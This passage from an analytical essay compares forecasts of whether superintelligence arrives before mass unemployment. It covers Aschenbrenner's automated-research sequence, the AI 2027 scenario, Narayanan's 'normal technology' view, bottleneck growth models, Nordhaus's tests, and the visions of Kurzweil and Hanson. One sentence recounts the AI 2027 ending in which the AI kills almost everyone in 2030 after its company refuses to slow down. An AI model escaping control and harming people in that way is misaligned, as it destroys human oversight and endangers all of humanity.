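Many people who expect superintelligence soon agree that most of the economy will adopt AI slowly, and they think this is why superintelligence will come first. If an AI company immediately uses a good enough model in its own research, the model's successors could far surpass human experts while other employers are still learning to use the original. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes this as the dominant view at the AI labs, under the heading "The Economic Singularity Will Follow Superintelligence". The magazine uses "economic singularity" to mean explosive growth, but on this view mass unemployment would also come after superintelligence.

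### Why AI companies might automate their own research early

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this order in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he describes an AI researcher's job as fairly straightforward: read the literature, think of an idea, test it with an experiment, interpret the result and start again. People do all of this on computers, so automating it doesn't require robotics. Some of the field's biggest advances were also very simple. One amounts to adding each neural network layer's input to its output.

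AI researchers can often check their results quickly. This sets their work apart more than being done on computers does, since accountants and many lawyers work on computers too. Chan and colleagues note that AI has recently improved in mathematics and programming by making its own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. The same method suits AI research, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the new version does better. In biology, the equivalent test may be slower, costlier and harder to interpret. AI companies also hold useful training data. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) mention in *AI 2027* the companies' own large codebases, which give a model examples of this kind of work.

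AI research is lightly regulated. Nobody needs a licence to do it, whereas a hospital or law firm may have to keep a qualified person responsible for the work. Mistakes also matter less in research. A research team can survive a hundred failed ideas if the next one succeeds, but a payroll system that gets one salary in a hundred wrong will soon lose its customers. AI researchers' high salaries also make automating their work more worthwhile. A machine that costs $200,000 a year to run is too expensive to replace a clerk on $50,000, but it is far cheaper than an AI researcher on $1 million.

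But some of the job is much harder to check. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth studying, and they may not learn for months whether they chose well. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the skill of choosing well research taste, and they expect machines to acquire it later than coding because feedback is slow and there are few examples to learn from. Aschenbrenner thinks the last 10% of an AI researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate.

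The tasks left to humans limit how much automation can speed up research. If programming takes half of a researcher's week and machines make it instantaneous, the researcher can work at most twice as fast. If machines do 90% of the work, the limit is tenfold. Erdil and Barnett observed in 2025 that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion of progress. We would expect this from the arithmetic above, so it is weak evidence about what will happen once machines can do the whole job.

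Even if ordinary work is worth more than research, as Erdil and Barnett argue, an AI company that automates its own research gets a better model, which it can sell for office work.

### Aschenbrenner's sequence

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that better algorithms were making AI about half an order of magnitude more efficient each year, so the same computing power achieved roughly three times as much. Ten years at that rate would give five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI models released four years apart, which he likens to the difference between a preschool child and a bright high-school student.

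In his sequence, AI first becomes able to do an AI researcher's whole job, which he thought could happen by the end of 2027. The company then runs enough copies to equal 100 million researchers. He based this estimate on how many chips he expected the companies to have by then and on the assumption that people think at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute. A leading lab had only a few hundred researchers and engineers in 2024. He thought the copies would soon work at ten or even a hundred times human speed. He supposed that a million times more research effort would make algorithmic progress only ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

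Aschenbrenner allowed for so much waste mainly because experiments need computing power, and adding 100 million machine researchers wouldn't give a company more chips. He credits his friend James Bradbury with the most compelling version of this objection. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet the thousand or so people inside the labs make most of the progress on the best models. If academics contribute little because they lack computing power, machine researchers could have the same problem. Aschenbrenner replied that until recently most academics weren't working on large language models, and that they don't know the companies' methods. He also argued that better researchers get more out of the same chips. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that most projects could get by on between a third and a tenth of the computing power if researchers avoided bugs and ran only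 the most informative experiments.

Inference Magazine is more pessimistic. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times as much computing power, which suggests that chips are the main constraint. Chips that are running machine researchers also can't run experiments. The magazine concludes that a company should run no machine researchers until their ideas are better than the best humans' ideas, since more ideas of the same quality would only lengthen the queue of experiments. That conclusion goes too far, because a machine that merely caught bugs would free some chips for other experiments. But the argument is a good reason to doubt that the number of copies matters nearly as much as their quality.

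Whether progress would keep accelerating after the first burst depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, a rate that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have tried to estimate. Aschenbrenner thought a million-fold increase in effort would advance AI a great deal even if the acceleration eventually faded.

He also gave a slower timetable that allows for the parts of research that are hard to automate. In 2026–27, AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. In 2027–28, it can do more than 90% of the work and at least triples the speed. In 2028–29, progress is at least ten times as fast, and superintelligence follows. During this period, he wrote, people may "still be getting haircuts normally".

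Aschenbrenner expects the wider economy to change afterwards. Superintelligent machines first learn the office work that earlier AI couldn't do. Then they solve robotics, which he considers mainly a problem of algorithms because the hardware is already progressing well. Until there are enough robots, people do the physical work in factories under AI direction. He thinks robotics might delay these changes by a few years, and that growth of 30% a year or more could follow. Laws might still require human lawyers and doctors.

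He says much less about how to build millions of robots than about how to speed up AI research. But slow progress in robotics would only let plumbers keep their jobs for longer, and wouldn't change the order he predicts.

### Why better models might overtake slow employers

Christiano expected somewhat weaker AI to transform the economy before the strongest AI arrived. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner argues that weaker models take a lot of work to install, which is a reason to doubt Christiano's view.

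Suppose an insurance company wants to use a model that reads claims well but keeps no record of last week's cases and can't operate the company's software. Staff need two years to connect the model to their records, rewrite their procedures and check its answers. Before they finish, an AI company releases what Aschenbrenner calls a "drop-in remote worker", which can join video calls, read the company's files and use the same programs as everyone else. The insurer can take it on much as it would a new employee, and would have done better to wait for it. If many firms are in this position, they will never get the full value out of the intermediate models, and AI's economic value will jump when the drop-in worker arrives, which Aschenbrenner calls a "sonic boom".

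Customers are paying for models that fall well short of a drop-in worker. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* puts generative AI revenue at an annual rate of $175 billion, which suggests that these models are already very useful. The claim could still be right about the largest gains, which may require firms to reorganise around the technology.

Even so, a sonic boom would not by itself put superintelligence first, because the jump in economic value would begin at about the same time as the automation of research. The order would still depend on how quickly the drop-in worker spread, which might depend partly on how AI companies used their chips. The computing power that runs 100 million machine researchers could instead do a large part of the office work in a country the size of the United States, but a company racing its rivals towards superintelligence may prefer to keep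 much of it for research.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, describes a scenario of this kind month by month. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for the central events, but their median dates were somewhat later. The speeds in this table compare OpenBrain's algorithmic progress with what its staff would achieve without AI.

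| Date | Inside OpenBrain | In the wider economy |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast | Some workers automate routine parts of their jobs |
| Late 2026 | The company releases a model ten times cheaper than its last | AI takes some jobs and creates others; junior programmers struggle |
| March 2027 | AI surpasses the best human coders; progress is 4 times as fast | The company keeps its best models to itself |
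| July 2027 | Progress has been 10 times as fast since June | The company releases a cheap remote worker; firms almost stop hiring new programmers |
| August 2027 | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers; progress is 25 times as fast | Most people still underestimate what is coming |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | Output grows very quickly |
| 2028 | The company releases its superintelligence to the public | People lose their jobs; by December, factories make a million robots a month |
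| 2029 | AI runs almost everything | Most people no longer do useful work and live on a generous basic income |

In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its new model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, because other parts of the research also take time. The company then uses its machine coders to build training exercises for skills the models are weaker at, such as research taste and working in large teams. By September it has 300,000 machine researchers thinking at about fifty times human speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

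The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the more hopeful one, the company slows down and people stay in control. The table follows the other, in which the company doesn't slow down. In 2028, people who have lost their jobs elsewhere find very well-paid work building robot factories, with a superintelligence giving them instructions through their phones and glasses. Most people can therefore still earn a living for a while after superintelligence arrives. The economic singularity happens only when robots replace the builders, one to two years later. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

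A scenario is not evidence that events will happen in this order. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the years up to 2026 mostly on existing trends, but they based the events of 2027 on their estimates of how much AI would speed up research. They thought it plausible that the progress they describe in 2027 would happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace it would take five years, giving other employers far more time to replace their staff.

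### How the 2025 predictions turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first part of the scenario with what had happened. They estimated that the quantities they had predicted were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026, after more data had come in, they raised the figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis.

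The results behind the average vary widely. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The best score on a test of real software problems was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The length of the coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

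AI's contribution to research speed was also behind schedule, and the superintelligence-first view depends on this more than on any other quantity. Lifland and Kokotajlo said this was mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the scenario had started too high.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the dates to mid-2028 to mid-2030. They have since brought their forecasts forward again. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace is a good result for a detailed forecast of a fast-moving technology. But the predictions for 2025 mostly continued existing trends, so they couldn't test whether machine researchers would get from automated coding to superintelligence in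 nine months.

### Who pays for the chips

AI companies need enormous amounts of money for chips and data centres, and most of it must eventually come from customers. Inference Magazine argues that profits from those customers have to pay for experiments and training. It guesses very roughly that a lab uses 60% of its computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and only 10% for experiments. If a company has to sell AI to most of the economy before it can afford to build a superintelligence, the economic singularity might have to come first.

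Investors can pay in advance, however. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 but spends $40 billion on computing power alone, so it depends on outside money. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that Aschenbrenner expected the largest technology companies to invest many hundreds of billions of dollars each, and to raise some of it by selling bonds. Something like this is happening. IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* projects that the five largest cloud companies will spend about $800 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, more than their operations bring in. Not all of that is for AI, but it is more than four times the $175 billion that generative AI earns in a year.

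A rough calculation shows how much the economy would have to change if investors insisted on a normal return. According to IEEE ComSoc, drawing on an analysis from Brookings, an American research institute, about $10 trillion of AI infrastructure would need $3.7 trillion of revenue a year by 2032 to return 10%, or 37 cents a year for every dollar invested. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2028, after three years of spending at the 2026 rate. Investment would total $2.4 trillion and, at the same ratio, would need about $900 billion of revenue a year, five times the present level.

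The number of jobs AI has to replace to bring in $900 billion of revenue depends on its price. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If employers pay as much for AI as for the people it replaces, AI has to replace work that accounts for 1.8% of that pay. If AI costs a tenth as much as people, it has to replace ten times as much work.

| Yearly AI revenue | Share of world pay replaced if AI costs the same as people | If AI costs half as much | If AI costs a tenth as much |
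|---|---|---|---|
| $175 billion (2026) | 0.35% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| $900 billion (end of 2028) | 1.8% | 3.6% | 18% |
| $3.7 trillion (2032) | 7.4% | 15% | 74% |

These shares are probably too high, because they are calculated as if all the revenue came from replacing paid workers. Many customers use AI for entertainment or for work they would never have hired anyone to do. But spending may keep growing. If it doubled in both 2027 and 2028, the three-year total would be $5.6 trillion and the required revenue would be about $2.1 trillion, or 4% to 41% of world pay.

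If superintelligence arrives by 2028, AI companies could pay for it while most people still had jobs, though unemployment might already be a serious problem. The objection is much stronger for later dates. In 2032, if AI cost a tenth as much as human labour, earning the necessary revenue could require machines to be doing most of the world's paid work already.

Investors may also lose patience. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investment in AI can keep growing at its present rate until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why it might not. If investors pulled back before AI companies had automated their research, the companies would have to earn the money for new chips before buying them, and other employers would have more time to adopt existing models.

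## The view that neither singularity arrives as a sudden event

Chace, Christiano and Aschenbrenner disagree about the order, but all expect AI to reach a point after which events move quickly. Other writers doubt there will be such a point. If AI changes the economy over several decades, one firm and one occupation at a time, neither singularity will have a date, and it may be impossible to say which came first. People already disagree about whether the technological singularity has begun. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Six days later the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported that experts thought we were not.

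### Why better models might change work slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known statement of this view. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it.

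Arvind Narayanan developed the argument in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. The transcript, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), divides AI's effect on the economy into four stages. Models gain new capabilities, which is happening quickly. Companies turn these into products, such as coding agents. Early users learn by trial and error how to work with the products. Finally, firms and whole industries reorganise around them. Narayanan expects this last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

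He compares it to the electrification of factories. A steam engine used to drive all the machines in a factory through belts and gears. Owners gained little when they replaced it with an electric generator and changed nothing else. They took about 40 years to learn that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let them rearrange the factory around an assembly line. They also had to train, hire and dismiss workers differently, under new labour laws.

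Poor reliability is another reason for delay. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An employer can hand tasks over to an AI agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of them, but if the agent fails unpredictably at 30% of attempts on any task, someone has to check everything it does.

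Even a perfect coding agent would leave much of a software engineer's job untouched. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. If coding became instant and nothing else changed, an engineer would work one and a half times as fast. Narayanan expects people in many professions to become more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

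Narayanan concludes that nothing an AI company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He thinks today's models could transform the economy, but only after a couple of decades spent making them reliable, connecting them to firms' systems, supplying them with professionals' unwritten knowledge and changing regulations. Releasing a better model doesn't by itself accomplish any of this.

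He makes an exception for a future discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo predict exactly this kind of discontinuity, so slow adoption so far is not evidence against them.

Narayanan argues separately that even successful self-improvement would not automatically produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles are outside the laboratory. New medical treatments often need clinical trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes it impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead. These are good reasons to think that a superintelligence couldn't change everything at once, but much weaker reasons to think that nobody could build one. Superintelligence could therefore still arrive before most people lost their livelihoods.

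The comparison with electricity is also open to doubt, because AI can do some of the work of reorganising a firm, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. An AI agent can read a firm's manuals, write the software that connects it to the firm's records and draft new procedures for the staff. To the extent that AI can install itself, each better model shortens the stage that Narayanan expects to be slowest. A new company built around AI also has no old procedures to replace. But an agent can't grant itself a medical licence or accept legal liability, and a customer may not trust it however well it works. AI will probably spread through offices much faster than electricity spread through factories, and more slowly through hospitals and courts.

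The case for gradual change depends heavily on which past technology is the right guide. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over transformative AI are mostly about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about AI. That would help explain why the two sides have remained far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk Magazine, 2026) suggests that their starting beliefs may be the reason.

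Narayanan's forecast is also partly a hope. He thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI did what people wanted. He wants governments to prevent it, but admits they may not. Chace would reply that competition will defeat any country that tries.

Gradual change could also end in an economic singularity. Twenty or forty years of reorganisation might leave most people unable to earn a living, even if this didn't happen in any single year. Narayanan can rule this out only if his claim about crane operators stays true as the machines improve, which doesn't depend on how quickly they are adopted.

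### How bottlenecks limit growth

Economists have a different reason to expect gradual change. If production requires many tasks, the ones machines can't do will hold back the rest. Economists call these tasks weak links or bottlenecks, and sometimes call the idea the "O-ring" theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to this idea.

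The economist Charles Jones points out that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now roughly 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, but "you and I are not 100 million times more productive" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

Aghion and colleagues applied the idea to AI. As a simple example, suppose all production consists of ten tasks, each occupying a tenth of the workforce, and every unit of output needs all ten in fixed amounts. Machines then learn to do nine of them at no cost. All the workers move to the tenth task, so ten times as many people are doing it, and output rises tenfold. It can't rise any further, however good the machines become at the other nine.

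This limit depends on the assumption that extra work on the nine free tasks can't make up for a shortage of the tenth. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, firms use about σ% less of it relative to the other. In the example, σ is zero, which means the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

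Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula for other values. If a share *s* of all income goes to tasks that become free, and nobody changes jobs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If workers are equally good at every task and move to the ones that remain, the exponent becomes 1 / (1 − σ). With 90% of tasks free, the two formulas give these results:

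| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No gain | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

"At most tenfold" is therefore true only under particular assumptions, and a modest change in σ can make the limit a hundred times higher.

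Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, almost all of which find values below one. They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power increased enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share on them.

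With σ at 0.3, making all the work software does infinitely productive would raise output by less than 2%, because software is only about 2% of the economy. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. These are one-time gains, not yearly growth rates. They are on the low side because they leave out what the displaced office workers would produce in other jobs.

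Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

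The dates are not precise. To estimate how much work firms had automated in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their March 2026 draft is labelled preliminary, and they warn that the numbers might change.

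Even if the tenfold limit is right, a tenfold gain is enormous. Over 30 years it is growth of 8% a year, and over ten years it is 26% a year. If it took less than nine years, it would count as a growth explosion while it lasted.

Bottlenecks also move as AI improves. If people still do 10% of all tasks and machines learn to do nine-tenths of those, people are left with 1%, and the limit in the fixed-proportions example rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects to Jones and Tonetti on these grounds. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in their fastest scenario, but the blog post forecasts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come earlier than they do. The objection has some merit, since that scenario relies on data about the computer industry from 1987 to 2017, before large language models were in wide use.

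Others have found that bottlenecks hinder growth less than they seem to. The default settings of Epoch AI's GATE model imply a σ of about 0.6, and Potlogea and Ho report that growth usually still accelerated greatly when they made the bottlenecks much tighter. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including bottlenecks and regulation, and concluded that none decisively ruled it out.

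Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, but they think it is very unlikely to happen soon because several assumptions would all have to hold. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on machine-made goods rather than switch to personal services or scarce physical things. Firms would need customers for the extra output. Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

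If the bottleneck argument is right, bottlenecks also protect people's livelihoods. When nine of ten tasks cost nothing and only people can do the tenth, customers' money goes to the people who do it. In Jones and Tonetti's scenario where machines can never do some of the work, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero. An economic singularity could then happen only if most people could not do the remaining work, perhaps because it required rare skills.

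The argument applies much less to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks in AI research, above all computing power, differ from those in the rest of the economy.

Weak links could also make harm arrive more suddenly than benefits. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single link can cause serious harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering couldn't run the whole economy, but a criminal might use it to hack the financial system.

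### Nordhaus's tests for a growth explosion

William Nordhaus reasoned that if computers and other information technology can replace ordinary inputs well enough to cause a growth explosion, signs of it should appear beforehand in economic statistics. He proposed seven tests, mostly using American data, and only two came out positive.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching explosion | Did he find it? |
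|---|---|---|
| Spending on information goods | Its share rises as prices fall | No |
| Productivity | It grows faster and faster | No |
| Capital's share of income | It rises | Yes |
| Capital per unit of output | It rises faster and faster | No |
| Prices of capital goods | They fall faster and faster | No |
| Information technology's share of all capital | It rises | Yes |
| Wages | They grow faster and faster | No |

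Nordhaus concluded that a growth explosion was not near, and more recent data give little reason to disagree. Capital's share of American business income has kept rising, from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 in Jones and Tonetti's figures, which is consistent with an approaching explosion. But computers' share of income has fallen, which is evidence against one, although this share is not quite the same as Nordhaus's measure of information technology.

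Economic growth has not visibly accelerated. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that annual American growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years from 2002 to 2024. These were 2004, when a housing bubble was starting, and 2021, when the country was recovering from the Covid recession. Productivity has picked up lately, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the causes probably predate generative AI. They also find that the data centre boom has raised memory chip prices, whereas Nordhaus's test requires capital goods prices to fall faster.

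However, the tests may give very little warning. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines keep improving at their historical pace and get three possible futures, depending on how much work machines can ever do. Growth explodes in one, fades in another and stays moderate in the third, but the three are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Even in the explosive future, the statistics would look normal for the first few decades.

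The tests also cannot rule out the view that superintelligence comes first, because a superintelligence that an AI company kept for its own research might not affect any of the test results.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

In October 2026 the Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) that one number connects many of these disputes. He joked that superhuman AI is like fusion power, always 20 years away. Most of the post first appeared online 21 years earlier as *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), his review of a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

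The elasticity of demand for computation measures how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more than before, and the elasticity is above one. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, and the elasticity is below one.

According to Quiggin, if the elasticity is below one, computers do mostly what they do already, but almost for free. Their contribution to growth shrinks to nothing, and the rest of the economy continues to grow slowly. If the elasticity is above one, computing takes over more and more of the economy, and those parts begin to improve as fast as computers do. His example was communications, where progress in the kinds that could be digitised jumped from 4% or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990. He wrote that a few years of 70% growth across the economy would make most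 economic calculations irrelevant. Growth continues at around 3% only if the elasticity is very close to one, a condition he called a knife-edge.

He suggested that it might stay there because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where each equal improvement takes many times more computing power than the last. Exponentially cheaper computers would then produce only steady progress.

This supports gradual change less strongly than the title of his post suggests. If steady growth requires an elasticity of almost exactly one, a small change in either direction could end it. In 2005, Quiggin declined to rule out growth faster than any before. The elasticity is also unlikely to be constant. For decades, people bought computing mainly to calculate, communicate and store information, and their demand for those uses is limited. But if computing can do a whole job, employers can also buy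 it with money they would have spent on wages. If AI becomes reliable enough to do such jobs, demand could grow much faster than it has in the past, and the historical figures would be a poor guide.

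## The view that humans are enhanced along with machines

Most forecasts of either singularity assume that machines improve while people stay roughly the same, but a few writers expect people to improve too. If human abilities rose as fast as AI's, the technological singularity would be partly a change in people. People might then remain worth employing and be able to follow changes too fast for anyone unenhanced.

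### Vinge's case for amplifying people

In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a superhuman computer. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain itself. He used the term "intelligence amplification" for the approach that builds on people. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

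Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" than AI alone. In his view, AI researchers had to work out what human intelligence is and then build a machine that had all of it. The hardest problems are already solved in people, so an engineer only has to add to what is there. He thought amplification was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing, and that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

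Many of his proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, to find out what a person could do with a program that already beat almost everyone. He wanted decision-making software to take guidance from its users as well as give them advice. He thought the internet was developing fastest of all and might bring about the singularity before anything else.

The claim that amplification is easier looks weaker now than it did in 1993. AI companies built language models without first working out what intelligence is. They trained very large networks on human writing, and many of the models' abilities emerged from the training. Adding to the brain does require some understanding of how it works. Vinge saw this difficulty. He thought a link carrying 100 bits a second would help stroke patients, because the brain could learn to use it, but that adding a fast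 connection on top of the existing senses would be vastly harder. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, with the electronics in place while the brain formed. Tools that stay outside the skull avoid the problem, which is why they have spread much further.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was also safer, but could not. One of his reviewers warned that it would create "a rather sinister elite". People evolved to compete, so an amplified person might be more dangerous than a machine designed from scratch. Even so, the best outcome he could imagine was for humans to become their own successors. He still included amplification among the possible paths in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005).

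### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, uses "the Singularity" to mean the merger of people with machines. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, he describes it as the point at which we expand our brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. The arrival of superintelligence is a separate event, which the book's jacket puts about a decade earlier.

| Date | What Kurzweil expects |
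|---|---|
| 2029 | AI reaches human level, by which he means the level of the best person at each skill |
| 2030s | AI becomes superintelligent; people begin to connect their brains to the cloud |
| 2045 | The merger has expanded human intelligence at least a millionfold |

The connection would depend on nanobots, microscopic robots that travel through the bloodstream and communicate with individual neurons. A person who wondered about something would get the answer from the cloud as if it were their own thought. In la Repubblica's *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024), Kurzweil admits that present brain implants, such as Neuralink's, carry far too little information. When the interviewer asks why he hasn't changed his two dates in 19 years, he replies that biotechnology will fully mature between them.

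Kurzweil expects three technologies to advance one another. Cheaper computing produces better AI. AI helps scientists simulate cells, then organs and eventually the whole body, so they can test treatments a thousand times faster than in human trials. Better knowledge of biology and engineering at very small scales make the nanobots possible. He attributes this progress to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design. As evidence, he calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the book as it had in 2005.

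That is good evidence about computers but much weaker evidence about brains. Simulations can replace trials only once they are accurate enough for regulators to trust, and until then a brain implant has to be tested in people. Narayanan described trials of 10 to 15 years. If AI designed a working nanobot at the start of 2029, even the shortest of these would keep it out of general use until 2039.

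The millionfold figure has a similar weakness. Kurzweil says computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months, so a thousandfold increase takes a little over 13 years. If the artificial part of a mind had a thousand times the capacity of the biological part in 2032, it would have a million times the capacity in 2045. His forecast fits this trend well, but he gives no reason to think that a mind with a million times the computing power would be a million times as intelligent.

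Kurzweil doesn't expect a sudden jump. In an October 2024 interview, transcribed in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*, he rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion and predicted exponential progress instead.

### What happens to work before the merger

Kurzweil has become less sure that people will keep their jobs. He told Fortune (2017) that "we have already eliminated all jobs several times in human history". He pointed out that 38% of Americans worked on farms and 25% in factories in 1900. By 2015 those figures had fallen to 2% and 9%, and new kinds of work had replaced the old.

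He repeated the argument to la Repubblica in 2024, but he also advised against starting a career in programming and expected the traditional model of employment to break down. He suggested a universal basic income could provide a safety net from the 2030s, when he expects food, clothing and housing to be very cheap. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes a more recent interview in which he said everyone would be wealthy by today's standards, but "we won't necessarily have jobs as such". He called it "really unclear" how society would deal with that.

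These statements imply an order, though Kurzweil doesn't present one. If most jobs disappear in the 2030s, the economic singularity will arrive at about the same time as superintelligence and perhaps ten years before the merger is complete. That order undermines his assurance that AI will be an extension of people and not a competitor. On his dates, AI matches the best humans in 2029, but people can't connect their brains to it until some time in the 2030s. In between, an employer can use the AI without a person connected to it.

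At an event in Barcelona in March 2025, an interviewer asked Kurzweil what people would do with their extra years of life if AI did most of the work. According to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*, he answered that people and AI would become "all one", and that we would be much better at language, art and music. That may be true, but it doesn't explain who would pay us for these skills.

Kurzweil often adds that smartphones already extend our brains. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, is alarmed that people have become so used to this, and describes a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity. Whether merging with AI would be good is separate from whether it would keep people employable. A phone makes its owner more capable, but other applicants for the same job have phones too, and an employer can still buy software instead of hiring any of them.

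### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) proposed a different way for human minds to share in the machines' progress. He imagined scientists learning to scan a brain in fine detail and to model how each small part responds to signals. They could then run the whole model on a computer, and it would behave like the original person. They wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new computer without knowing how all of it works. Hanson later called these copied minds ems, short for emulations.

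Hanson estimated in IEEE Spectrum that the first em might cost billions of dollars but the millionth copy only thousands. Employers could train one em for a job and then copy it as often as they liked.

His 1994 paper uses the example of a contract lawyer who has become an em. Someone offers to lend her the money to buy a computer for a copy of herself, and the copy will repay the loan from its earnings. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life will be worth living, and the copy can make the same decision. Copying continues until lawyers' pay has fallen to about the lowest amount she would accept. Even if most other lawyers refuse to copy themselves, their pay will fall too, because a few willing ems can fill the whole market.

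In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects competition to push almost all wages to within about four times the cost of an em's hardware and supporting services. If these cost $5,000 a year, few jobs would pay more than $20,000. Many humans couldn't live on that, but ems could, because they need no food and can have comfortable virtual homes.

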